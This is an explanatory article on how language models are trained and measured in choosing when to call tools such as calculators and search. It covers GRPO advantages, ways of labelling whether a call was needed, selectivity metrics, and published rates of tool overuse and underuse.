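# Training language models to decide when to use tools, and what selectivity costs in accuracy

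## What is a language model deciding when it chooses whether to use a tool?

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Without tools, it can use only that text and its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Researchers call the facts and skills a model can reproduce from its weights alone its parametric knowledge. Developers can also connect a model to tools such as a calculator, a search engine or a code interpreter, which runs code the model has written. The model can still answer directly, and often should. Selective tool use means calling a tool on the questions where it helps and answering the rest from the weights.

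Most research on training models to decide when to use tools studies open models, which anyone can download, with 3 to 32 billion weights. The leading commercial systems of late 2026 are much stronger, so figures from small open models may not apply to them.

Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026) observe in *Knowing When to Ask* that people use a calculator for 347 × 28 but not for 2 + 2, while language models do not make this distinction by default.

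Given 2 + 2, a model that answers directly writes "4", then a marker that ends its turn, and the job is over. It can treat 347 × 28 the same way. It might write out the working (347 × 30 is 10,410, less 694, which makes 9,716), or it might produce a plausible four-digit number that happens to be wrong. The route through a calculator has more steps:

1. The developer's program places a description of the calculator in the model's context, meaning the text that the model reads as it predicts the next token. The description gives the tool's name, its purpose and the inputs it accepts.
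2. The model writes a request such as `{"name": "calculator", "arguments": {"expression": "347 * 28"}}`, between markers that set it apart from ordinary prose.
3. The developer's program detects the markers and passes the expression to the calculator, which returns 9716.
4. The program adds 9716 to the context.
5. The model continues from the longer text and writes the answer, 9,716.

The structured text in step 2 is a tool call, and its format varies between systems. In Kumar and colleagues' system, the model writes a short Python program, such as `print(347 * 28)`, and searches by calling a function inside such a program. In OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, each call has a name, inputs and an identifier that lets the application match each result to its call. The model only writes text. Anthropic's equivalent guide for the Claude models, *How tool use works*, says, "The model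 never runs anything on its own."

*OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) describes how the model continues generating with each tool result added to its context, possibly making another call. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) uses the common name for this mixture of reasoning and tool calls, tool-integrated reasoning.

### Whether to call, which tool, and what to put in the call

"Deciding" is a loose word for what happens just before step 2. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the choice depends on which token is selected. When users switch off written-out reasoning in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with 8 billion weights, the first token determines the choice because it is either the marker that opens a tool call or ordinary text.

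*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how wording affects this choice by changing a single verb in coding requests. The model often called a tool when asked to "write" a function but answered in prose when asked to "discuss" the same function. On 200 test tasks, the call marker's average probability was 0.85 with neutral wording and 0.004 with verbs like "discuss". When the researchers removed the template that shows the format of a call, Qwen3-8B almost stopped calling tools. When they kept the template but removed all tool descriptions, it called nearly every time, whatever the verb. They included only tasks on which the verb swap worked, so the figures overstate how reliably one word controls the outcome. Still, the difficulty of each task stayed the same throughout, which shows that a model can call a tool, or fail to, for reasons unrelated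 to whether it needs one.

A model can also ask the user for more information or admit that it cannot answer. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) treats these as separate kinds of response, alongside direct answers and tool calls. An example in Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* shows why a model may need to ask. If a user asks "What's the weather?" without naming a place, a weaker Claude model may call the weather tool anyway and fill in New York. Looking up the weather is sensible, but the model has made up the location.

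A model can correctly decide to call a tool and still use it badly. For example, it might correctly turn to the calculator but enter 347 * 82 when the problem requires a different calculation. Search leaves more room for such mistakes, because a query has no single correct wording and the results may be irrelevant. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*, accordingly treat whether to search, how to phrase the query and how to use the results as separate targets for training. Kumar and colleagues examined the mistakes their trained 7-billion-weight model still made on MuSiQue, a test that requires chains of linked facts and that they had kept out of the training data. They traced 48% to irrelevant search results and another 14% to the wording of the query, mistakes that better judgement about when to search would have done little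 to prevent.

Some requests, such as sending an email or reporting this morning's share prices, require a tool because parametric knowledge is not enough. The model has a choice only when it could answer with or without a tool. In those cases, both calling a tool unnecessarily and failing to call one that would help have drawbacks.

### What a wrong choice costs

Tool calls take time. Every call that the developer's program handles adds at least one round trip between program and model, and Anthropic warns that for light tasks this overhead can exceed the work itself. Kumar and colleagues tested an untrained baseline, Qwen2.5-7B, on 500 school arithmetic problems. The model generated an average of 781 tokens per question when the prompt required a tool every time, and 367 when the prompt left the choice open. Accuracy was 91.8% when tools were required and 91.4% when they were optional, a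 difference of two questions.

Each tool call costs little, but the charges add up. OpenAI charges $10 per thousand web searches, plus the usual token price for the text they return, and a code interpreter session starts at three cents. One needless search on each of a million easy questions would cost $10,000 before token charges. Search results can cost money more than once, because Anthropic counts them as input again in later turns of the conversation. Tools also add to the bill when the model doesn't use them. Making tools available to Claude Opus 5.5 adds 286 tokens to a request, on top of the tool descriptions. Those 286 tokens cost roughly a tenth of a cent at the $4 per million input tokens listed in Anthropic's *Pricing*.

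Needless tool calls may also make answers worse. Zeng and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B attempt each problem in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions, eight times without tools, and selected the problems it solved at least half the time. With tools, its accuracy on those problems fell from 97.0% to 91.7%. They attribute the drop to the extra text that calls add to the context, which is plausible, but their experiment does not isolate that cause. The same eight attempts also seem to have been used both to select the easy problems and to calculate the 97.0%, so lucky runs inflate the baseline, and some drop would appear even if tools did no harm.

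On hard problems, models lose accuracy by not calling tools. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, since superseded, scored 11.9% without tools on the GSM8K problems it usually failed, and 62.9% with them. Part of that gap is luck, because some problems were classed as hard only because the model happened to fail them, but luck is unlikely to explain all 51 points. Yet Zeng and colleagues also found that Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-8B often made no tool call on problems they got right less than a fifth of the time without tools.

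### Three ways to train the choice

A developer can make a model more or less likely to use tools by adding a sentence to the prompt, and Anthropic suggests several. These sentences don't contain information about which questions a particular model gets wrong, so researchers use training for that.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, fits the main training methods into one formula. Each method takes some texts and adjusts the weights to make their tokens more or less probable:

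update = average over texts and tokens of (coefficient × the change in weights that makes the token more probable)

The methods differ in where the texts come from and in what sets the coefficient.

In supervised fine-tuning, the texts are example attempts and the coefficient is always 1, so the model learns to imitate them. Kumar and colleagues built such a baseline from the model's own tool-using attempts that ended in a correct answer. The model can learn to be selective only through the choice of examples, so if every example includes a tool call, it learns to call tools.

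Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same question. The usual method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other and uses a frozen reference model to limit how far the weights drift. For tool use, the pair might be two correct answers, one with few tool calls and one with many. Zeng and colleagues constructed similar pairs.

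Reinforcement learning has the model produce its own attempts, called rollouts, as training goes on. A checker gives each attempt a reward, typically 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The coefficient is the attempt's advantage, meaning how much better it did than expected. Some methods get the expectation from a critic, a learned estimate of the chance that an attempt will succeed. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeekMath introduced, does without one. It samples several attempts at the same question and compares them with each other:

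advantage = (reward of the attempt − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model makes four attempts at 347 × 28. One calls the calculator and answers 9,716. The other three multiply in prose and get the wrong answer. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct attempt (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. Some researchers compute the standard deviation with one less than the group size in the denominator, as in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026), which would give +1.5 and −0.5. Groups are larger in actual training. DeepSeekMath used 64 attempts per question, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), on the company's later reasoning models, reports 16.

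GRPO gives that +1.73 to every token the model wrote in the successful attempt, including the marker that opened the call, the expression, the final answer and any pointless remarks. That is the result we want here, because the attempt succeeded by using the calculator.

If a model makes four attempts at 2 + 2, two with a calculator and two without, and all four end with 4, every reward is 1. The mean is also 1, so every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a tiny number to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero.) The update therefore does nothing to discourage the two needless calls. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that when k of G attempts are correct, the update is the contrast between the correct and incorrect attempts multiplied by √(k(G − k)) ÷ G, the standard deviation of the group's rewards. That multiplier is 0.43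 for one success in four, 0.5 for two in four, and zero when the attempts are all correct or all incorrect. Using solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, they calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous.

### The tests that recur

Researchers measure selectivity on a fairly small stock of question sets:

- GSM8K: school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic.
- MATH: problems from high-school mathematics competitions.
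- AIME: the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a much harder contest on the way to the olympiad.
- GPQA: multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at graduate level.
- HotpotQA: questions that require linking two facts from Wikipedia.
- 2WikiMultihopQA: Wikipedia questions of a similar kind, more of which small models can answer unaided.
- MuSiQue: questions that chain together two to four facts.
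- TruthfulQA: questions to which a popular answer is false.
- FinQA: calculations from figures in companies' financial reports.

Kumar and colleagues tested how well a model can answer from its weights alone on five of these benchmarks. They gave Qwen2.5-7B five attempts at each question without tools and counted the questions it missed every time. It missed 3% on GSM8K, 57% on 2WikiMultihopQA, 76% on HotpotQA, 91% on FinQA and 93% on MuSiQue. This model would therefore do well by never calling a tool on GSM8K and always searching on MuSiQue. Deciding question by question is more useful on 2WikiMultihopQA, where the model needs a tool for just over half the questions. The 3-billion-weight version missed 68% of that benchmark, so the larger model could answer at least one question in ten that the smaller one could not.

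## How can one tell whether a tool call was needed?

A tool call is worth making if it raises the chance of a correct answer by enough to cover its cost. Zeng and colleagues write this as a rule. Give a correct answer a value, express the cost of the tool in the same units, and call only if

(chance of a correct answer with the tool − chance without it) × value of a correct answer > extra cost of using the tool

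Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and a tool call costs 0.05. OpenAI charges one cent a search, so these values fit someone who would pay 20 cents for a correct answer. If a model gets a question right 95% of the time alone and 97% of the time with a tool, the call gains 0.02 and costs 0.05, so the model should skip it. If the tool raises accuracy on a harder question from 20% to 60%, the call gains 0.40 for the same 0.05, so the model should make it.

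If calls carry no penalty, both the harder and the easier question justify one, because even a gain of 0.02 is more than zero. Zeng and colleagues note that a gain of one in ten thousand would then be enough. This is the case in training whenever the model's reward depends only on the final answer. A call without a penalty can still be a mistake if the tool makes answers worse, as it may have done for Qwen2.5-7B on easy GSM8K problems.

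The rule uses two probabilities of a correct answer, one with the tool and one without, and the one with the tool is harder to estimate. *To Call or Not to Call* separates a model's need for help, which depends only on the model and the question, from the benefit of a call, which also depends on what the tool returns and how the model uses it. Need limits the benefit. For example, a model that is right 95% of the time without the tool can gain at most five percentage points, so with a penalty of 0.05 per call, even a perfect tool can only break even.

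A model can need help and still get none from the tool. In one of the paper's experiments, GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, described 500 entities that users had mentioned in real chats, once without web search and once with it. Another model scored the descriptions for factual accuracy, and the researchers sorted the scores into low, middle and high bands. Without search, 350 descriptions fell short of the high band. Search moved 154 of them to a higher band and left 188 in the same band. It also lowered 48 of the 150 that had scored high without it. The model wrote only one description per entity with search and one without, so some of this movement is noise.

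Llama-3.2-3B, a much smaller model, gave a clearer example on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with large numbers. When it was free to use a calculator, it did so on 97% of the problems and got 2% right. When the researchers counted its calls on only 20% of the problems and its unaided answers on the rest, it got 14% right. It badly needed help with the arithmetic, but it couldn't use the calculator well enough to benefit.

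Most researchers measure need anyway, because they can do so with just the model and an answer key.

### A judge's opinion or the model's own record

The quickest way to label a call is to ask a person or another language model whether it was necessary. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, judges calls during training. Its instructions define a call as necessary only if "a competent model" could not answer correctly without the tool, and they exclude calls made for convenience, such as trivial arithmetic or double-checking. But the model in training may be much less capable than the competent model assumed by the judge. If the judge treats 347 × 28 as trivial, it will label a calculator call unnecessary even for a small model that usually gets the product wrong.

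Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, argue that whether a tool is needed depends on both the model and the question. They gave four open models the same 4,000 arithmetic problems, ten times each without tools, and counted a model as needing a calculator for any problem it got wrong at least once. By that standard, Qwen3-8B needed one for 14% of the problems, Qwen3-4B for 21%, Llama-3.1-8B for 41% and Llama-3.2-3B for 52%. If each problem had a single label for all four models, many of the labels would therefore be wrong for at least one model. On TruthfulQA the shares were much closer, between 26% and 31%, but the models still differed in which questions they could answer.

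Cheng and colleagues also complain that judged datasets rely heavily on obvious cases, such as fetching today's weather and paraphrasing a paragraph. Any labelling method would get those right. The hard cases are questions that some models can answer and others can't.

However, a model's own record of answering without tools can miss irrelevant calls, where the tool can't help. Zeng and colleagues count these as tool overuse, along with redundant calls, where the model could have answered alone. Suppose a model doesn't know when a treaty was signed and calls a weather service. The record shows that it couldn't answer alone, so the useless call is labeled as needed. A judge who reads the call would catch this.

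Judges are also useful in long tasks, where the model clearly needs tools but individual calls may be unnecessary. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026), which trains models that work with images, includes an audit of 300 judged runs per model. The audit sorts unnecessary calls into four faults: collecting evidence the model already has, pursuing something irrelevant, picking the wrong tool, and ignoring the result. Training nearly eliminated the first fault, but picking the wrong tool remained the most common one, which a single label for the whole question would not have shown.

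Instead of a judge's opinion, *Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a record, made by people, of the facts and intermediate results that a solution to each task could draw on. It covers 191 long tasks, such as checking an expense claim against receipts and a policy. A program credits each call that uncovers one of these items for the first time or prepares for such a call. The effective interaction rate is the share of calls that earn credit, averaged over successful runs. Among the 27 recent models tested, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra each solved 93.2% of the routine tasks, but Astra made 14.7 calls per task with a rate of 81.8%, while Terra made 18.6 with a rate of 72.1%.

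A model can make fewer calls without a larger share of them being useful. On 127 tasks that both models solved, Kimi-K3.1-Pro made 27.0 calls per task and its predecessor Kimi-K3 made 29.7, but Kimi-K3.1-Pro's effective rate was 2.6 points lower. The maps may leave out useful exploration, and the method credits a call for finding a fact even if the model already knew it.

*AdaVDR* (2026), which studies systems that research questions about videos, combines the two approaches. It counts a call as necessary if the information was useful and the same model can't recover it when the call is bypassed. This comes closest to the ordinary meaning of "needed", but it takes extra work for every call, whereas a tool-free record takes a fixed number of attempts per question.

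### How many right answers make a question easy?

A model may get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next, so the useful measure is its tool-free accuracy, the share of repeated attempts it gets right with tools switched off. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) makes the model answer without tools and labels the task by whether it succeeds. With a single attempt, a question that the model gets right 30% of the time without tools would have a 30% chance of being labeled "no tool needed".

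More attempts help, but researchers have to choose a cut-off, and they have chosen very different ones. Kumar and colleagues place a question within the model's competence if it gets at least one of five attempts right. Zeng and colleagues require at least four of eight when they sort problems into simple and complex. Cheng and colleagues require all ten of ten.

Take the question that a model gets right 30% of the time. The chance that it fails five times in a row is 0.7⁵, or 17%, so the one-in-five rule puts the question within its competence 83% of the time. The chance of at least four right in eight is 19%, so the half-of-eight rule usually puts the question beyond it. The chance of ten right in ten is 0.3¹⁰, about six in a million. The same calculation for other questions gives the chance that each rule says the model needs no tool:

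| Tool-free accuracy | At least 1 right in 5 | At least 4 right in 8 | 10 right in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 0.5% | almost 0 |
| 30% | 83% | 19% | almost 0 |
| 50% | 97% | 64% | 0.1% |
| 80% | almost 100% | 99% | 11% |
| 95% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 60% |

The lenient rule and the strict one err in opposite directions. If a tool would raise the model's accuracy from 30% to 60%, a call is well worth a penalty of 0.05, yet the one-in-five rule will usually count it as overuse. If the model is already right 95% of the time without the tool, a call can't gain more than the penalty, yet the ten-in-ten rule classifies the tool as needed 40% of the time. In those cases, a sensible direct answer counts as tool underuse, meaning that the model went without a tool it needed.

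Guessing makes the lenient rule worse, because a model that picks at random on a four-option question like those in GPQA will get at least one of five attempts right 76% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues defend their strict cut-off by arguing that a model which is only sometimes right may still benefit from help. That is a fair argument where mistakes have serious consequences. Raising accuracy from 95% to 97% justifies a call if the penalty per call is 0.01, but not if it is 0.05. Choosing a cut-off therefore amounts to choosing a penalty for tool calls, although researchers seldom present it that way.

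Kumar and colleagues tested how much their choice of cut-off mattered by re-scoring the stored answers of a 3-billion-weight model trained with CARL, their method for crediting each step of an attempt separately. Under the one-in-five rule, the model called a tool on 49.6% of the questions within its competence. This fell to 38.7% when they required three right answers in five, and to 33.5% when they required five in five, so about a third of the apparent overuse disappeared without any change in the model's behaviour. For a model trained with Search-R1, an earlier method that rewards only correct final answers, the rate fell only from 85.2% to 84.1%. The CARL model therefore called less often on questions that the original model answered more reliably, while the Search-R1 model called at nearly the same rate on all of them. This difference is more informative than any single percentage.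 The cut-off mattered much less for training. When the researchers retrained the CARL model with the two stricter labels, average accuracy over five benchmarks was 48.0% and 47.5%, against 48.0% with the original label.

A researcher could reduce the noise by making many more attempts per question. Zeng and colleagues ran 1,024 tool-free attempts per question for part of their work. For a question with a true accuracy of 30%, that reduces the standard error to about 1.4 percentage points, compared with about 20 points for five attempts. But it takes a lot of computing time. Kumar and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU to make five attempts at each of 16,000 questions with a 7-billion-parameter model. At the same rate, 1,024 attempts at each would take about 2,500 hours.

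Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that precision still doesn't settle how high a model's tool-free accuracy on a question must be before a call counts as unnecessary. They ask only that the model call tools less often as that accuracy rises. In their data, tools began to hurt Qwen3-8B on questions where its tool-free accuracy was above about 80%. After they trained the model on pairs of answers that favoured fewer calls, that threshold rose to 95%. The threshold depends on how well the model uses its tools, so no fixed cut-off can suit every model.

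*SAAS* (2026) accounts for the uncertainty by adding a third label, "undetermined", between questions that need search and questions that don't. Training penalizes every search on questions that don't need one and only surplus searches on questions that do. It doesn't penalize searches on undetermined questions. This seems sensible, since five or ten attempts are least informative in the middle of the range.

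Labels can also go out of date, because training changes what a model can do. *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) first trains the model to answer questions both with and without search, and only then records how well it answers without tools.

### Scoring a model that can choose

With a label for each question, researchers can sort a model's choices into four cells. Cheng and colleagues report all of them:

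| | Model called a tool | Model answered directly |
|---|---|---|
| Tool needed | a: good call | b: underuse |
| Tool not needed | c: overuse | d: good direct answer |

The simplest summary is the mismatch rate, the share of questions in cells b and c. Cheng and colleagues found rates from 26.5% to 54.0% on arithmetic. This measure can favour a model that never calls a tool. Qwen3-8B needed a calculator for only 14% of those problems, so its mismatch rate would have been 14% if it had always answered directly, compared with its actual rate of 41.7%.

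The call rate, meaning the share of questions on which the model makes at least one call, is more informative when reported separately for hard questions (a tool needed) and easy ones (no tool needed). At 7 billion weights, Kumar and colleagues' CARL model called on 97.8% of hard questions and 38.6% of easy ones, a gap of 59 points. Search-R1 called on 95.4% and 82.6%, a gap of 13 points. A model that always calls, never calls or calls at random has a gap of zero.

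An invented example shows how the other common scores behave. Suppose a model needs a tool for 40 questions out of 100. With the tool it gets half of those right, and without it none. It gets the other 60 right either way. Four versions of this model differ only in when they call, and each makes at most one call per question:

| Version | Calls on 40 hard questions | Calls on 60 easy questions | Correct answers | Correct answers per call | F1 | MCC |
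|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always calls | 40 | 60 | 80 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Never calls | 0 | 0 | 60 | no value | 0.75 | 0 |
| Calls at random, one question in ten | 4 | 6 | 62 | 6.2 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Selective | 36 | 12 | 78 | 1.6 | 0.86 | 0.69 |

Lin, Chen and colleagues use an F1 score with "search not needed" as the class to detect. Precision is the share of the model's direct answers that were to questions where the model needed no tool. Recall is the share of those questions that it answered directly. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). The selective version scores highest, but the version that has stopped calling tools altogether still gets 0.75.

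Lin, Chen and colleagues compared two models trained from Qwen2.5-7B, one that searched on every question and one that could not search. The model that could not search answered fewer questions correctly (27.6% against 39.4%) but had the higher F1. Their F1 measured how well a model detected questions that didn't need a search, so the model that always searched scored zero. The other model's reported F1 was 27.6 out of 100, although their formula, applied to the average counts they give, yields about 43. With "search needed" as the class to detect, the same counts would give about 84 to the model that always searched and zero to the other. An F1 score therefore means little unless the reader knows which class it detects and what a model would score by always or never searching.

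MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, doesn't have this problem. In the letters of the four-cell table, it is

MCC = (a × d − b × c) ÷ √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

For the selective version, MCC is (36 × 48 − 4 × 12) ÷ √(40 × 60 × 48 × 52), or 0.69. It stays the same if the two classes swap places, and it is zero for calls made at random. For a model that always or never calls, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which is scored as zero by convention. Cheng and colleagues use MCC to test classifiers that predict need from a model's internal activity, because it works better than F1 when one class is much larger than the other. MCC would work equally well on the calls themselves.

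The weakest measure in the table is correct answers per call, which Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) named tool productivity in *Acting Less is Reasoning More*. It ranks random calling on a tenth of the questions far above selective calling, 6.2 to 1.6. A model that gets 60 questions out of 100 right with 20 calls has a productivity of 3.0, while one that gets 90 right with 100 calls has only 0.9. The second model makes 80 more calls and gets 30 more questions right. By the decision rule, the first is the better choice only if avoiding a call is worth more than 30 ÷ 80, or 0.375, of a correct answer, which is rarely true of a search.

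Wang and colleagues' own results include a model with higher productivity, measured as correct answers per search, but a slightly lower value per question once searches are counted against it. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, one of their 3-billion-parameter models got 35.5% right with 1.01 searches per question, while the Search-R1 model they compared it with got 40.3% right with 1.74. The new model's productivity was 51% higher. But if a correct answer counts as 1 and each search subtracts 0.05, its value per question was 0.305, against 0.316 for Search-R1. Another version of their method raised both accuracy and productivity, so the problem is with productivity as a measure and not necessarily with the training. The average of 1.01 searches also doesn't show that the model was selective, since searching once on every question would give nearly the same average.

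Average calls, overall call rate and productivity all improve when a model simply stops calling tools, so they can't be used to tell whether it has become selective. Comparing the two call rates can reveal selectivity, as can MCC, but neither measures whether the calls helped, so accuracy should be reported too, especially on the hard questions. All these scores depend on labels drawn from a particular model's record, so they are fair only for comparing models trained from the same starting point, as Lin, Chen and colleagues warn about their F1.

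The decision rule can also be used as a score, the number of correct answers minus a penalty for each call. With a penalty of 0.05, the selective version in the example scores 75.6 and the version that always calls scores 75.0, so choosing carefully gains little. With a penalty of 0.20, the selective version scores 68.4 and each of the others scores 60.

*To Call or Not to Call* compares models with an ideal chooser that sees the answers with and without the tool and keeps the better one. On the 500 entity descriptions, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, since superseded, scored 0.85 without search, 0.86 when it had to search every time, and 0.85 when it chose for itself, searching for 32% of them. The ideal chooser scored 0.94 and searched for 39%. Some of the 0.09 gap between the ideal chooser and the model's own choices comes from luck, because the ideal chooser also benefits when one answer is better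 by chance, which no model could know in advance.

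## How often do models make the wrong choice?

Published estimates range from almost none to more than half of all questions. Much of the variation comes from the tests, especially how well the available tool suited the questions and the prompt's instructions about using it.

### Calls on easy and hard school problems

In the broadest survey, Zeng and colleagues tested 16 models on the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K. They used each model's eight attempts without tools to split its problems into the "simple" and "complex" groups described earlier. They then had the model attempt the problems eight more times with a Python interpreter and counted its calls.

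A model that chose well would call tools much more often on its complex problems than on its simple ones. The six commercial and open models that the researchers accessed through an online service averaged 0.53 calls per simple problem and 0.58 per complex one. Six ordinary open models averaged 0.86 and 0.93. The table also includes ReTool-32B, which its developers trained by reinforcement learning to run code as it reasons. The last column of the table combines the two groups, weighted by size.

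| Model | Simple: accuracy without → with tools | Calls per simple problem | Complex: accuracy without → with tools | Calls per complex problem | All problems: without → with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.3% → 95.0% | 0.10 | 11.2% → 17.0% | 0.20 | 95.3% → 91.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0% → 86.5% | 0.86 | 11.9% → 62.9% | 0.88 | 85.2% → 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99.3% → 94.2% | 0.98 | 9.0% → 20.1% | 1.26 | 96.3% → 91.8% |
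| ReTool-32B | 98.1% → 91.8% | 3.09 | 13.0% → 12.2% | 2.90 | 94.9% → 88.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.2% → 97.6% | 0.56 | 8.1% → 10.3% | 0.92 | 96.1% → 94.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% → 39.4% | 0.70 | 23.2% → 8.9% | 0.58 | 77.3% → 34.2% |

Some models differed from the average. GPT-5.2 called the interpreter twice as often on complex problems, though still rarely, and Qwen3-8B called it about two-thirds more often. Llama-3.2-3B called it less often on the problems it found hard, and using it made the model's answers worse on both those problems and the others.

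Some of the rows look unreliable. Claude Haiku 4.5 is recorded as failing 959 of the 1,319 problems more than half the time, while Llama-3.2-3B, a far weaker model, failed only 227. A fault in the test setup, perhaps in how it extracted answers, is a more likely explanation than bad arithmetic. Gemini 3 Pro's 196 complex problems, against 45 for Qwen3-8B, look doubtful for the same reason, so Gemini's 51-point gain may partly reflect how well the setup recorded its answers.

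### How much of the drop is luck?

Zeng and colleagues do not describe any new attempts without tools, so the lucky runs mentioned earlier probably make the baseline look better than it is on simple problems throughout the survey. A rough calculation shows by how much.

A problem that a model really solves half the time lands in the simple group 64% of the time. Its recorded score then averages 61%, but eight fresh attempts would average 50%. GPT-5.2's simple problems averaged 99.3%, so few of them could be like that. If such problems accounted for every miss, there would be about 23 of them among 1,260, and fresh attempts would lower the baseline by about 0.2 points, compared with the measured drop of 4.3. For Gemini 3 Pro, the same calculation gives about half a point out of 11.5.

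Luck matters more in the complex group because the group is small. On the same assumption, it would account for about 4 of the 5.8 points that GPT-5.2 gained there, but only about 3 of the 51 that Gemini gained.

The combined scores in the last column don't have this problem because they involve no sorting. Of the 15 models whose group sizes the researchers give, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and SimpleTIR-7B did better overall with the interpreter. The figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 are doubtful, and SimpleTIR-7B's developers had filtered out attempts with useless turns during training.

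### The same question with 1,024 attempts

In a second analysis in the same paper, Zeng and colleagues combined GSM8K with the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems and sorted the problems into 11 bands by tool-free accuracy. They measured that accuracy over 1,024 attempts per problem, so luck could hardly have affected the sorting. They then ran eight attempts with tools. If models judged their own ability well, they would call tools less often in each higher-accuracy band.

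The number of tool calls stayed roughly level whether a model usually or rarely solved a problem without tools. Qwen3-8B made 2.2 calls per problem on those it solved without tools more than 90% of the time, which was more than it made on problems it rarely solved. Tools helped Qwen3-8B and ReTool-32B most where their tool-free accuracy was between 20% and 40%, and Gemini 3 Pro most between 10% and 30%. They helped Qwen2.5-32B up to about 70% and hurt it above that. For Qwen2.5-7B and the two Llama models, tools lowered accuracy in every band. The survey had shown Qwen2.5-7B gaining 14 points on its complex problems, so some of that gain probably came from an unluckily low baseline.

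Zeng and colleagues conclude that models underestimate what they know. But the call counts stay level, which is just as consistent with a model that makes no estimate and calls tools out of habit or because of how the user worded the request.

The call counts also depend heavily on the setup. In the survey, Qwen3-8B made 0.56 calls per simple GSM8K problem and 0.92 per complex one. Elsewhere in the paper, the same untrained model makes 2.2 calls per GSM8K problem and gets 86.1% right, compared with 94.6% in the survey. The researchers do not explain the difference. This much variation within one paper is a good reason not to treat any single call count as a fixed property of a model.

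### Answers lost without a call

Needless calls can't explain all of the harm in the GSM8K survey. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.10 calls per simple problem, so at most one attempt in ten included a call. For calls alone to lower accuracy by 4.3 points, they would have to spoil more than 40% of those attempts. On the 15 AIME problems that GLM-4.6, an open Chinese model, usually solved without the interpreter, its accuracy fell from 85.0% to 69.2% when it had the interpreter, yet it made only 0.07 calls per problem. Even if every call had ruined an answer, accuracy would have fallen by only 7 points, though 15 problems is a small sample.

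Merely having a tool available may make a model's answers less accurate. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 questions in ten subjects that a model should be able to answer from its weights. They paired each question with a tool from the same subject that could not answer it, such as a tool that looks up the properties of chemicals for a question about a neutron's electrical charge. Across six models, correct answers fell from 98.2% without the tool to 63.5% with it.

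The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, though it called the tool on only 7.8% of questions. It could identify an anemometer (an instrument that measures wind speed), but when it had a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Grok 4.1 Fast, from xAI, called the tool on 16% of questions and answered all 500 correctly. A test that counted only needless calls would rank Flash-Lite above Grok.

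It is arguable how bad this behaviour is. A model given only a weather tool might reasonably act as a weather service, and some operators would want it to. The six models also date from 2024 and 2025. But prompting reduces the failure, which suggests that the models misinterpreted what having the tool implied. When Paturi and colleagues added a short instruction saying that tools are optional and don't limit what the model may answer, Flash-Lite rose to 64.4% and Llama 3.3 70B from 38.0% to 83.6%. The instruction also reduced GPT-OSS-20B's tool use on questions that did need the tool, from 94.4% to 72.4%. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* similarly reports that prompts discouraging tool use cut calls on hard tasks as well as easy ones.

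### Too many calculations, too few searches

Cheng and colleagues examined individual choices, which can't be determined from average call counts. They labelled each question by their ten-out-of-ten rule, then gave the same four open models a calculator for the arithmetic problems and a search tool for the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, and recorded when each model called the tool.

The mismatch rate, which counts missed and wasted calls together, varied less between models on TruthfulQA than on arithmetic, but it never fell below a quarter of the questions on either. Their counts also give the call rate separately for questions where each model did and didn't need the tool:

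| Model | Arithmetic: call rate when needed | Arithmetic: call rate when not needed | Arithmetic: mismatch | TruthfulQA: call rate when needed | TruthfulQA: call rate when not needed | TruthfulQA: mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% | 41.7% | 32% | 18% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% | 26.5% | 40% | 34% | 41.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 14% | 38.5% | 43% | 21% | 30.8% |
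| Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 31% | 54.0% | 26% | 17% | 32.8% |

Qwen3-8B overused the calculator, making needless calls on 38.2% of all arithmetic problems and missing a needed call on only 3.5%. It underused search, skipping needed searches on 17.9% of questions and searching needlessly on 13.2%. The smaller Qwen3-4B showed the opposite pattern, using the calculator too little and search slightly too much. A single correction, such as a prompt telling the model to use tools less, would therefore help either model on one kind of question and hurt it on the other.

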